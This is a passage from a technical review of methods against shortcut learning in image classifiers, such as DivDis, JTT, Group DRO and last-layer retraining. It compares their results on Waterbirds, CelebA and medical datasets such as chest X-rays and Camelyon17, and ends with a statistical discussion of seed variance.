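Most methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts need some training examples that break the pattern, such as cows on sand. Three of them appear in nearly every comparison:

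- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) uses a group label for every training image, such as "cow on sand", and puts more weight on whichever groups have the highest loss.
- JTT ("just train twice") trains a first network, treats the images it gets wrong as likely exceptions, and gives them extra weight when training the final network.
- Last-layer retraining, in the version known as deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the frozen features of an ERM network and fits a new final layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group.

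Group DRO and JTT rely on training examples that break the correlation, so they have nothing to use when the correlation is complete. Lee and colleagues showed this on MNIST-CIFAR, their name for Shah and colleagues' pictures of a digit above a vehicle. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, ERM, Group DRO and JTT identified the vehicle no better than chance, while DivDis reached just over 75% accuracy. As Lee and colleagues gradually made the training data more like the uncorrelated target data, DivDis's advantage shrank until the methods scored about the same.

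Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. They removed the 240 of its 4,795 training images that show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. They also removed the mismatched images from several tasks built from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

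| Method | Waterbirds (shortcut: background) | CelebA, open mouth (shortcut: lipstick) | CelebA, "attractive" (shortcut: smiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ERM | 7.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 59.8% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 61.3% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 68.5% |

This is an uneven contest, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. DivDis had unlabelled images that included the missing combinations, plus 16 labels for choosing a head, and it was the only method designed for complete correlation. A more telling comparison on Waterbirds is with an ensemble of two ordinary networks, which scored 34.8%. Using target labels to choose between the two networks only raised this to 36.0%, so the diversity loss was essential. (It is odd that two ordinary networks did so much better than the single ERM network in the table. Scores this low may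 depend heavily on details of training.)

Lee and colleagues also gave two other methods labelled target images. DivDis with four labels beat both ERM with 128 extra labelled exceptions and last-layer retraining on 128 balanced images. Neither of the other methods used the unlabelled images, so the comparison reflects the benefit of those images as well as that of the diversity loss.

Ordinary ensembles can be more useful than their Waterbirds score suggests. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of a pretrained network and a fine-tuned copy, and found that the averaged network correctly classified many images that both networks got wrong. They illustrate this with a picture of a brown dog on grass. One model uses shape and background, and scores the picture 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for cow. The other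 uses shape and fur, and scores it 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for camel. Averaging their scores gives 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel, so the ensemble correctly picks dog.

Averaging the two models' predictions works because their shortcuts lead to different wrong answers. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so if both models are wrong, their average must be wrong too. The collages, MNIST-CIFAR, Waterbirds and these CelebA tasks all have two classes, so they are close to the worst possible tests for averaging. Lin and colleagues built a multi-class variant of Colored MNIST with several spurious features, on which the ensembles generalised better than the individual models.

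### When the training data contain exceptions

In the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, a few training images don't fit the correlation between the shortcut and the label. The usual CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

DivDis does much worse than JTT on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% against 81.1% when both methods are tuned on that metric. On standard Waterbirds the two are close, at 85.6% and 86.7%. JTT may do better on CelebA because it gives extra weight to images like those of the blond men, whereas DivDis does not.

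But tuning on worst-group accuracy requires validation images with group labels. Without those, researchers can tune on average accuracy, but JTT's worst-group accuracy then drops to 40.6% on CelebA and 62.5% on Waterbirds. DivDis stays at 55.0% on CelebA and falls only to 81.0% on Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues found that even accuracy on held-out source data was a good guide for choosing DivDis's settings. DivDis is therefore the better choice on CelebA unless researchers can label the gender of people in the validation set, in which case JTT is better. But DivDis still gets nearly half of the worst CelebA group wrong, so it isn't much use there with or without those labels.

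Newer work also suggests that JTT's published score is fragile. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) collected worst-group accuracies from earlier papers. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reran the same methods, using one optimiser for all of them and no choice of stopping point.

| Method | Waterbirds, published | Waterbirds, Alavi | CelebA, published | CelebA, Alavi |
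|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 74.1% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | 90.7% | 86.3% | 89.3% | 87.6% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 80.6% | 81.1% | 49.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

JTT lost 31 points on CelebA. Last-layer retraining still performed well on both datasets, and it needs group labels for only a small set of images. If some labelled exceptions are available, last-layer retraining is a hard baseline to beat, and there should be a good reason to use a diversity method instead.

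### How much depends on the network?

Last-layer retraining can succeed only if the frozen features already describe the object as well as the shortcut. Alavi retrained the last layer on edited images and got a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% on bird photographs, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. The same method gave only 19.0% on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, where the network had been trained from scratch. Retraining that whole network gave 71.3%, so the images did contain enough information. Last-layer retraining failed because the original network had never learned to recognise the animals.

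The performance of diversity methods also depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT with many combinations of architecture and pretraining, using oracle selection. They tested on Waterbirds with complete correlation and on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object. For Office-Home, they trained on clip art and product pictures and tested on ordinary photographs. Switching from the best network to the second-best lowered the score by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy was well behind the best in every case. The network with the third-highest ImageNet accuracy failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

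The 82.4% that DivDis scored on Waterbirds depends on the choice of network. With the second-best network in Benoit and colleagues' experiments, DivDis scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. Someone with a new dataset would have to search for a suitable network, which requires labelled OOD data.

Training more models didn't close the gap. D-BAT with its second-best network scored 57.1% on Waterbirds whether it trained two, three, four or five models. An oracle picked the best model each time, so the constant score means none of the added models beat the first two. DivDis got worse with large numbers of heads, such as 64. More heads helped on the collages, presumably because they have four separate features to find, while Waterbirds is built around two.

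Benoit and colleagues then showed that the best network can depend on the unlabelled data. They used a split of CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five as the true labelling. They also took two spurious labellings from earlier work, one easy for an MLP (a plain fully connected network) and the other easy for a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network). The training set contained only images on which all three labellings agreed, so both spurious labellings fitted it perfectly.

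In each of the two versions of the unlabelled images, one spurious rule was wrong about every image and the other was right about half. D-BAT works best when the rule its first model learns is always wrong on the unlabelled data (see the previous section).

| Rule that is always wrong on the unlabelled data | D-BAT with an MLP | D-BAT with a ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's preferred rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
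| The ResNet-18's preferred rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The ranking of the two networks reversed even though the training set stayed the same. The unlabelled and test images came from the same distribution and changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the unlabelled data. It is also an extreme case, designed to produce a reversal, and it covers only D-BAT. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the network that performs best on one dataset will perform best on another.

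### When exceptions are few or mislabelled

Standard benchmarks contain many examples in which the shortcut doesn't match the label, at least in their validation sets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods with far fewer such examples. Most of their datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the version with a symmetric shortcut, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. All the methods started from the same ResNet-18, which the researchers had trained from scratch.

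The table shows worst-group accuracy on three of the datasets. Methods that needed group labels were given the true ones. In Squares, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the smiling task, the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark. RR-ClArC finds a direction in the network's features that tracks the shortcut and penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) edits images until the network's answer changes. If a teacher judges that the true label has not changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

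| Dataset | Before correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, smiling | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |

Last-layer retraining performs strongly on the standard benchmarks but had almost no effect on two of these datasets. It used only 32 balanced images, and the network had already trained on all of them. Delzer and Bender point out that the method's inventors recommend using images the network hasn't seen. The network also wasn't pretrained, so it may have lacked the right features.

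CFKD was the most consistent method, with the best average across groups in six of nine tests. But it had the help of a strong teacher, a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data. In practice the teacher would be a human expert. CFKD made four edits of each training and validation image, so the expert would have to judge about 4,000 pictures per dataset, whereas DivDis needed 16 labels.

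Having so few exceptions also made model selection unreliable. With two validation images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. Some methods did better with inaccurate group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to this unreliable selection.

Researchers would like to avoid labelling groups by hand. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which clusters a network's heat maps in the hope that each cluster reflects a different way of reaching an answer. It gave usable groups for five of the nine dataset versions but failed on blond hair, where the cues to gender are spread over the whole face. Even where it worked, finding the groups sometimes took so much tuning that Delzer and Bender doubt someone who didn't already know the shortcut could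 have done it.

Garg and colleagues use the network's mistakes to find the groups. Their neural classification tree sends each training image to its class's "easy" branch if the network classifies it correctly and to the "hard" branch if not, then trains separate outputs for each branch. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water. On CelebA, the hard blond branch received 73% of the blond men. Without group labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, close to Group DRO's published scores and far above ERM's.

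The first network's mistakes can include most of the exceptions to the shortcut but also some ordinary images. Suppose 95% of images fit the shortcut and the network answers by the shortcut 98% of the time. It misclassifies 98% of the exceptions (4.9% of all images) and 2% of the ordinary images (1.9% of all images). By this calculation, from Garg and colleagues' analysis, 72% of the mistakes are exceptions. If every image fit the shortcut, there would be no exceptions to find.

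Wrong labels make the first network's mistakes a much poorer guide to which images are exceptions to the shortcut. Suppose the network answers purely by background, 5% of images are exceptions and 10% of all labels are wrong. The network then disagrees with the label on 14% of images, made up of ordinary images with wrong labels (9.5% of all images) and correctly labelled exceptions (4.5%). About two-thirds of the images to which JTT gives extra weight would be mislabelled. This is a practical concern for CelebA, whose attribute labels are known to be inconsistent.

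Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, found that wrong labels can do more damage when they fall mainly on minority groups, even if the overall error rate is moderate. One reason may be that a waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" looks like another example of the shortcut working. A recent method designed for label noise handled random errors but performed substantially worse when errors were concentrated in minority groups.

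Jo and colleagues' own method does not use the network's mistakes. Within each class, it compares the pretrained features of the training images with those of a small reference set weighted towards minority groups, then gives more weight to training images that bring the two distributions closer together. They report that it had the best worst-group accuracy of the methods they compared, both with random errors and with errors concentrated in minority groups. But the method needs a validation set with correct labels, known groups and the same distribution as the test data, which is hard to get when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

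### Editing the shortcut out of the picture

Another solution is to edit the images so that, for example, cows don't always stand on grass. Alavi's method, PEEL, tries different edits, such as replacing the background, and measures how much each one changes the network's output. An automatic check and a small audit filter out edits that damage the object itself. The network then trains on the edited images, with a penalty for changing its answer when only the shortcut has changed.

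Removing one shortcut can increase errors caused by another, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with a linear model in which each cue adds to the score when it points to the right answer and subtracts from it when it doesn't. Suppose the animal counts for 2, the background for 4 and a watermark for 3. A cow on grass with a watermark typical of camels scores 2 + 4 − 3 = 3, which is positive, so the network gets it right. Once the network has learned to ignore backgrounds, the grass no longer offsets the watermark, so the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the answer is wrong. The worst case still improves, because a cow on sand with the camel watermark goes from −5 to −1. If the network also learns to ignore watermarks, every cow scores 2.

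The same thing happened with real bird photographs that had both shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on images with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. When 5% of the background edits also swapped in the wrong kind of bird and kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

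Without using group labels, a version of PEEL that finds its own candidate shortcuts from the network's mistakes scored 93.5% on standard Waterbirds, slightly better than last-layer retraining. But it could choose from a library of exact edits, which are possible because Waterbirds images are made by pasting cut-out birds onto backgrounds. When a generative model had to make the edits, the score fell to 80.0%. Only 14–43% of the edits that passed the automatic check changed the type of background. On CelebA, where no exact edit can change a person's gender, the method scored 42.8%, slightly below ERM's 44.8%.

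Part of the success on Waterbirds thus came from the way its makers built it. The diversity methods also owed part of their success to construction, because researchers had put the missing combinations into the unlabelled images. But construction gives researchers control. The tiles in a collage vary independently at test time, so a score of 50% on the truck test set means that the model isn't using the trucks. No collection of natural photographs supports so firm a conclusion. A single failure on such a test can refute a general claim, such as the idea that a bigger ensemble will eventually find every feature, but a success shows only that the method can work when the features separate cleanly and the unlabelled data suit it. Constructed datasets can't show how often real data meet those conditions.

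Worst-group accuracy is similarly limited, because it covers only the groups that someone has defined. Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to the cat and dog pictures and trained a network to ignore four of them. On images where only some of the other four were misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points. A benchmark that varied only the first four would have missed this drop.

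## Do the gains carry over to medical images?

Medical images are a harder test for the diversity methods than datasets that researchers built so that the features separate cleanly. They contain naturally occurring shortcuts. They also come from hospitals with different scanners, stains and patients, so a network that does well on held-out images from the hospitals it was trained on can fail on images from a new one.

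### Drains that give the answer away

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A drain is therefore good evidence that the patient has had a pneumothorax, but it appears only after doctors have diagnosed the condition and started treating it.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain.

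The network's AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the test cases had a drain, the overall AUC of 0.87 obscured most of the weakness on cases without one. The network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually benign.

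The labels may be partly at fault. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper on newer systems, notes that the CXR14 labels come from written radiology reports and that some images taken after treatment are still labelled positive. In such an image, the drain may be the only visible thing that matches the label. If many images are like this, the best in-distribution model uses the drain, and the problem is partly a structural mismatch.

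The drain can also make a network look biased by sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined the performance gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection on CheXpert, another X-ray collection. The gap was significant in the original data (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

Finding the drain problem took a radiologist's time, so Oakden-Rayner's team also tried an automatic search, clustering the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and comparing clusters with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, which would have strongly hinted at the problem. On X-rays of limbs, the same method barely separated the subgroups they already knew about. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification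 via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variables, so searching their features may not reveal those variables. Checking accuracy by age or sex doesn't help either if nobody recorded the attribute that matters.

### Images that reveal the hospital

A network can also use signs of where an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They kept a third set, from a group of hospitals in Indiana, for testing. The table gives AUC.

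| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both, pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did no better than a network trained on that hospital alone. The pooled score is high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

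A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but removing it would not have hidden the source. When Zech and colleagues divided images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

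Training on a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

To test whether networks exploit such differences, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 on the Indiana data. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. At those rates, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76.

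This is a structural mismatch, because the hospital helps predict the label in the pooled data. A method that searches only among near-optimal models would therefore probably reject a model that used information only from the lungs.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% intervals are 0.552 to 0.730 for the score of 0.641, and 0.645 to 0.819 for the score of 0.732. Part of the drop between hospitals may also come from differences in labelling, since Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Pooling may still have helped, because the network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest score of the three in Indiana.

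### Ten copies of the same medical model

D'Amour and colleagues applied their retraining protocol to two medical systems designed for real use. For the first, they fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal photographs. The copies differed only in their random initial weights at the fine-tuning stage.

AUC varied more between copies on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Smaller test sets give noisier scores, and the new camera supplied only 287 images against 3,712 in the ordinary set, but the difference in spread was still significant after allowing for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras but differed clearly in reliability on the new one, and the ordinary test results gave no reason to prefer either copy.

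The second system classified skin conditions. D'Amour and colleagues compared the ten copies' accuracy within each of four patient groups defined by skin type, then shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation would arise from group size alone. Accuracy varied between copies more than chance would easily explain in only one group, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). The other three groups had p-values of 0.29, 0.42 and 0.54. By chance alone, at least one of four independent tests would reach 0.03 about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

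### Tumour patches from five hospitals

The main medical test of the diversity methods is Camelyon17, as packaged in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shifts that occur in practice. Each image is a 96 × 96 pixel patch of stained lymph-node tissue from a breast-cancer patient, labelled positive if its central 32 × 32 square contains any tumour. The benchmark splits the data by hospital.

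| Split | Source | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hospitals | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three hospitals | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | A fourth hospital | 34,904 |
| OOD test | A fifth hospital | 85,054 |

Camelyon17 has no known shortcut comparable to the chest drain. According to *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023), the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, but also in their equipment and patients. A network may therefore rely on colours or textures that indicate tumours only at the training hospitals, and no one may be able to identify which ones.

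The dataset is smaller than its patch counts suggest. According to Miller and colleagues, all 85,054 test patches come from ten slides, and patches from the same slide share staining and a patient. The ID validation patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which probably makes ID scores too optimistic. *PRISM* (2026), a newer benchmark that uses the same data, also lets splits from the same hospital share slides, so it treats its ID results as an upper bound. Separating the slides would have left some splits with 0.1% tumour patches and others with 83%.

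Models trained in the ordinary way do well on images from their training hospitals but poorly on images from new ones. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch scored 96.6% on validation images from the training hospitals, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth.

Results also depend heavily on the random seed. The benchmark comes with ten copies of DenseNet-121 trained with different seeds. When Teney and colleagues refitted the last layer of each with ERM, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from 60.2% to 78.5%. The average was 70.8% and the standard deviation was 7.1 points, about three times the spread between ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images.

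### What the frozen features contained

Teney and colleagues used their gradient penalties to test whether these networks had already learned features useful for the new hospital. They froze one network and trained 12 linear classifiers on the 1,024 features it produces for each patch. Because the classifiers are linear, the independence penalty pushes them to weight the features differently from one another. The manifold constraint restricts this comparison to directions in which the features of real patches vary.

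The table shows the best classifier's accuracy at each hospital, averaged over six runs. The "penalty" versions include the manifold constraint as a term in the loss. The "projection" versions remove the off-manifold part of each gradient before comparing it with the others.

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9% | 68.4% |
| Independence only | 85.3% | 74.6% |
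| Independence and manifold, VAE penalty | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Independence and manifold, VAE projection | 88.2% | 76.3% |
| Independence and manifold, PCA penalty | 87.8% | 79.0% |
| Independence and manifold, PCA projection | 88.4% | 81.6% |
| The same, with fine-tuning and distillation | 88.4% | 82.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the two constraints. The ERM classifier scored almost the same on every run, so retraining the last layer with a new seed would not have found these better solutions. The frozen network had extracted features that work at the test hospital, but its own last layer used them poorly.

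These scores rely on oracle selection. The independence penalty produced some classifiers better than ERM and some worse, and the best at the validation hospital was typically not the best at the test hospital. The usual procedure in *WILDS* selects models on the fourth hospital, so it would probably have missed the 82.5% classifier.

A few labels from the test hospital would help a great deal in choosing between classifiers. Teney and colleagues held out 1% of the test patches, about 850, and found a correlation of 99.87% between models' accuracy on those patches and on the test set. That many patches is enough to tell a 68% classifier from an 82% one. It is less reliable for classifiers with similar accuracy, because an accuracy near 80% measured on 850 random patches has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The held-out patches also came from the same ten slides as the rest, so a hospital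 that labelled patches from its first few slides would still not know how well the classifier would do on the next patient's slides.

The first network, which gave the 82.5%, was also a favourable one. Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment on all ten networks.

| Network | ERM | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 76.2% |
| 4 | 60.4% | 75.5% |
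| 5 | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| 6 | 78.5% | 84.2% |
| 7 | 64.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 74.2% | 78.0% |
| 9 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| 10 | 60.2% | 63.7% |

The gains range from 0.9 to 15.1 points and average 6.8, so the first network's gain of 14.1 points is about twice the average. The tenth network reached only 63.7% even with the full method, presumably because its features contained less information that was useful at the test hospital.

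An oracle choosing among the ten ordinary networks would pick the sixth, which scores 78.5%. The full method beats that score by four points on the first network, and its best result across all ten networks, 84.3%, is almost six points higher. The advantage is still real, and training a dozen linear classifiers takes far less compute than training ten complete networks.

The gains may be smaller on other kinds of medical image. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of images of the same prostate tissue, one with the usual stains and the other taken in ten bands of infrared light, which carry chemical information that stains don't show. ResNet-50s trained from scratch scored 76.4% on new patients with the infrared images and 83.9% with those of stained tissue.

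The infrared images did contain the necessary information. When the team used another network to convert them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on the results scored 83.2%. The infrared classifier had learned to rely on simpler features. Replacing each infrared image with a single average spectrum, which destroys all shapes and textures, lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Doing the same to the stained images lowered it by more than 20 points. This looks like the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found in synthetic data, and according to Oh and colleagues, current robustness methods don't fix it. If a network never learned the shapes, its frozen features would give new classifiers little information about them.

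### DivDis at the new hospital

DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on images from the Camelyon17 test hospital. Lee and colleagues compared this with published results for other methods that also use unlabelled images. The table shows accuracy and how much it varied between runs.

| Method | Test hospital |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% ± 8.2 |
| DANN | 68.4% ± 9.2 |
| FixMatch | 71.0% ± 4.9 |
| CORAL | 77.9% ± 6.6 |
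| NoisyStudent | 86.7% ± 1.7 |
| DivDis | 90.4% ± 1.8 |

The difficulty of the new hospital's images doesn't alone explain why ordinary networks average 70.8% on them, because a network can classify 90.4% of them correctly. *WILDS* raises the concern that such difficulty could fully account for a drop in accuracy between hospitals.

Lee and colleagues set their 90.4% beside Teney's 82.5% as evidence that comparing answers scales better than comparing gradients. But the two experiments differ in almost everything else too:

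| | Teney and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they train | Linear classifiers on a frozen network | A whole network with several heads |
| Use of unlabelled images | To find the directions in which features vary | To make the heads' answers independent |
| Choice of model | Oracle, using all the test labels | By default, 16 labelled target images |

The first difference probably favours DivDis, because its network keeps training and can learn new features, while the frozen network is limited to the features that resulted from its seed. DivDis also had 600,030 unlabelled patches from a hospital outside the training set, and could adapt its features to them. The selection rule, however, favours Teney's method.

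It is also unclear how much of the 90.4% comes from diversity. Lee and colleagues don't report a version of DivDis on Camelyon17 without the mutual-information term, or an ERM baseline from the same code. NoisyStudent, which trains a network on an earlier network's predictions for unlabelled images, reached 86.7% with no diversity term. Diversity might explain the remaining 3.7 points, but some of those may come from the 16 labels or from tuning.

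D-BAT can fail when the labelled and unlabelled images are easy to tell apart, as images from different hospitals are, and DivDis might have failed here in a similar way. A head could have made its answers independent of the other heads' by splitting the new hospital's patches on some irrelevant detail. The high score means that at least one head avoided this.

### Pathology foundation models

Newer work on Camelyon17 often starts from a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many tissue images from other sources. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026), for example, fits its classifiers to features from one such model, Phikon. It uses the official hospital splits but says that, because of the outside pretraining, its results are not meant as a standard *WILDS* submission. Such scores can't be compared with the 82.5% or the 90.4%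 to judge a training method, since the network may have learned about other hospitals' stains from the extra images.

Features pretrained on images from more hospitals may still reveal which hospital an image came from. Researchers can check by training a classifier to predict the hospital from the frozen features, much as Zech and colleagues did with X-rays. If it succeeds, a tumour classifier built on those features could use the hospital as a shortcut, but whether it does depends on its training labels. If tumours are equally common at every training hospital, knowing the hospital doesn't by itself help predict them.

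A more direct check is to train a classifier on images from one hospital and test it on images from another. *PRISM* does this with eight foundation models and all 20 ordered pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals, whereas the standard benchmark has a single test hospital. It also measures calibration, because a classifier can rank patches well at a new hospital even when its predicted probabilities become unreliable.

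### DivDis and the chest drain

Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on the pneumothorax task in CXR14 to see whether one of its two heads would learn to use the lungs. The table gives AUC, with the variation between runs.

| Method | All cases | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.828 ± 0.001 | 0.904 ± 0.008 | 0.717 ± 0.005 |
| Pseudo-Label | 0.835 ± 0.004 | 0.904 ± 0.007 | 0.721 ± 0.007 |
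| DivDis | 0.836 ± 0.007 | 0.902 ± 0.006 | 0.737 ± 0.001 |

DivDis raised AUC by two points over ERM for patients without a drain and lowered it only very slightly for the others. This small improvement reduced the AUC gap between the two groups from 18.7 points to 16.5, so the chosen head still does much better when a drain is visible.

Accuracy rose from 88.3% to 93.4%, while overall AUC rose by less than a point. Much of the accuracy gain could therefore come from a change in the score threshold for classifying an image as positive, which affects accuracy but not AUC.

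The experiment also relied on someone having already labelled the drains, because Lee and colleagues chose the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain. They don't say whether this balance held separately among patients with and without a pneumothorax. If nearly all the images with drains came from patients with a pneumothorax, the drain would still have predicted the disease in the unlabelled set. DivDis works best when the two features are unrelated in that set, so a remaining correlation could be one reason for the small gain.

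### How large must an improvement be?

When scores vary this much between seeds, a method may score higher only because of a luckier run. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, estimate how often that happens in medical imaging. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues, whose work they build on, calculate the probability that the lower-scoring of two methods is really at least as good as the higher-scoring one. Christodoulou's team considers a probability above 5% a concern, and estimates that 86% of medical classification papers exceed that threshold.

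That earlier calculation allows for the limited number of test images but not for the seed. Sanchez and colleagues add the seed as a second source of error. For segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumour, the squared standard error of the difference between two methods becomes

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B) / n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here s_A and s_B measure how much each method's score varies between test images, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and n is the number of images. The new terms, δ_A and δ_B, are the standard deviations between seeds. For classification, the team simulates the same effect.

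The first part of the formula shrinks as the test set grows, but the seed terms don't. If both methods vary by one point between seeds, the standard error cannot fall below √2, or about 1.4 points. Even with unlimited test images, a one-point lead then has roughly a 24% chance of favouring the worse method, and reducing that chance to 5% takes a lead of about 2.3 points. In the simulations, realistic test sets required a lead of more than three points. For classifiers tested on fewer than 300 images, even a six-point lead is not enough.

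Averaging over k training runs divides the squared seed terms by k, whereas adding test images doesn't reduce them. With six runs of each method, the 24% falls to about 4%.

The table applies the seed part of the formula to the results above. It treats the published variation as the standard deviation between runs and ignores the limited number of test images, so the true risks are somewhat higher. Each risk applies to comparing a single run of one method with a single run of the other.

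| Comparison | Lead | Chance that the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation against constraints alone, Camelyon17 | 0.9 points | 37% |
| DivDis against NoisyStudent, Camelyon17 | 3.7 points | 7% |
| DivDis against ERM, X-rays, all cases | 0.8 points | 13% |
| DivDis against ERM, X-rays without drains | 2.0 points | Below 0.1% |

Averages over several runs are more reliable than this, so DivDis's lead over NoisyStudent is probably real. The benefit of distillation is still doubtful. The gain on X-rays without drains looks secure only because Lee and colleagues' runs varied so little. If the true variation between seeds were one point, as Sanchez and colleagues assume, the risk would be about 8%.

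Whether Teney's gain is convincing depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Ordinary Camelyon17 networks with different seeds differ so much that, by the same formula, a lead between single runs would have to exceed 16 points to be convincing, so 14 would not be enough. But Teney and colleagues compared classifiers on the same frozen network, which removes that source of variation, and the best classifier beat ERM on all ten networks. This is good evidence that better classifiers exist, but weaker evidence of what a hospital would get in practice, without an oracle.

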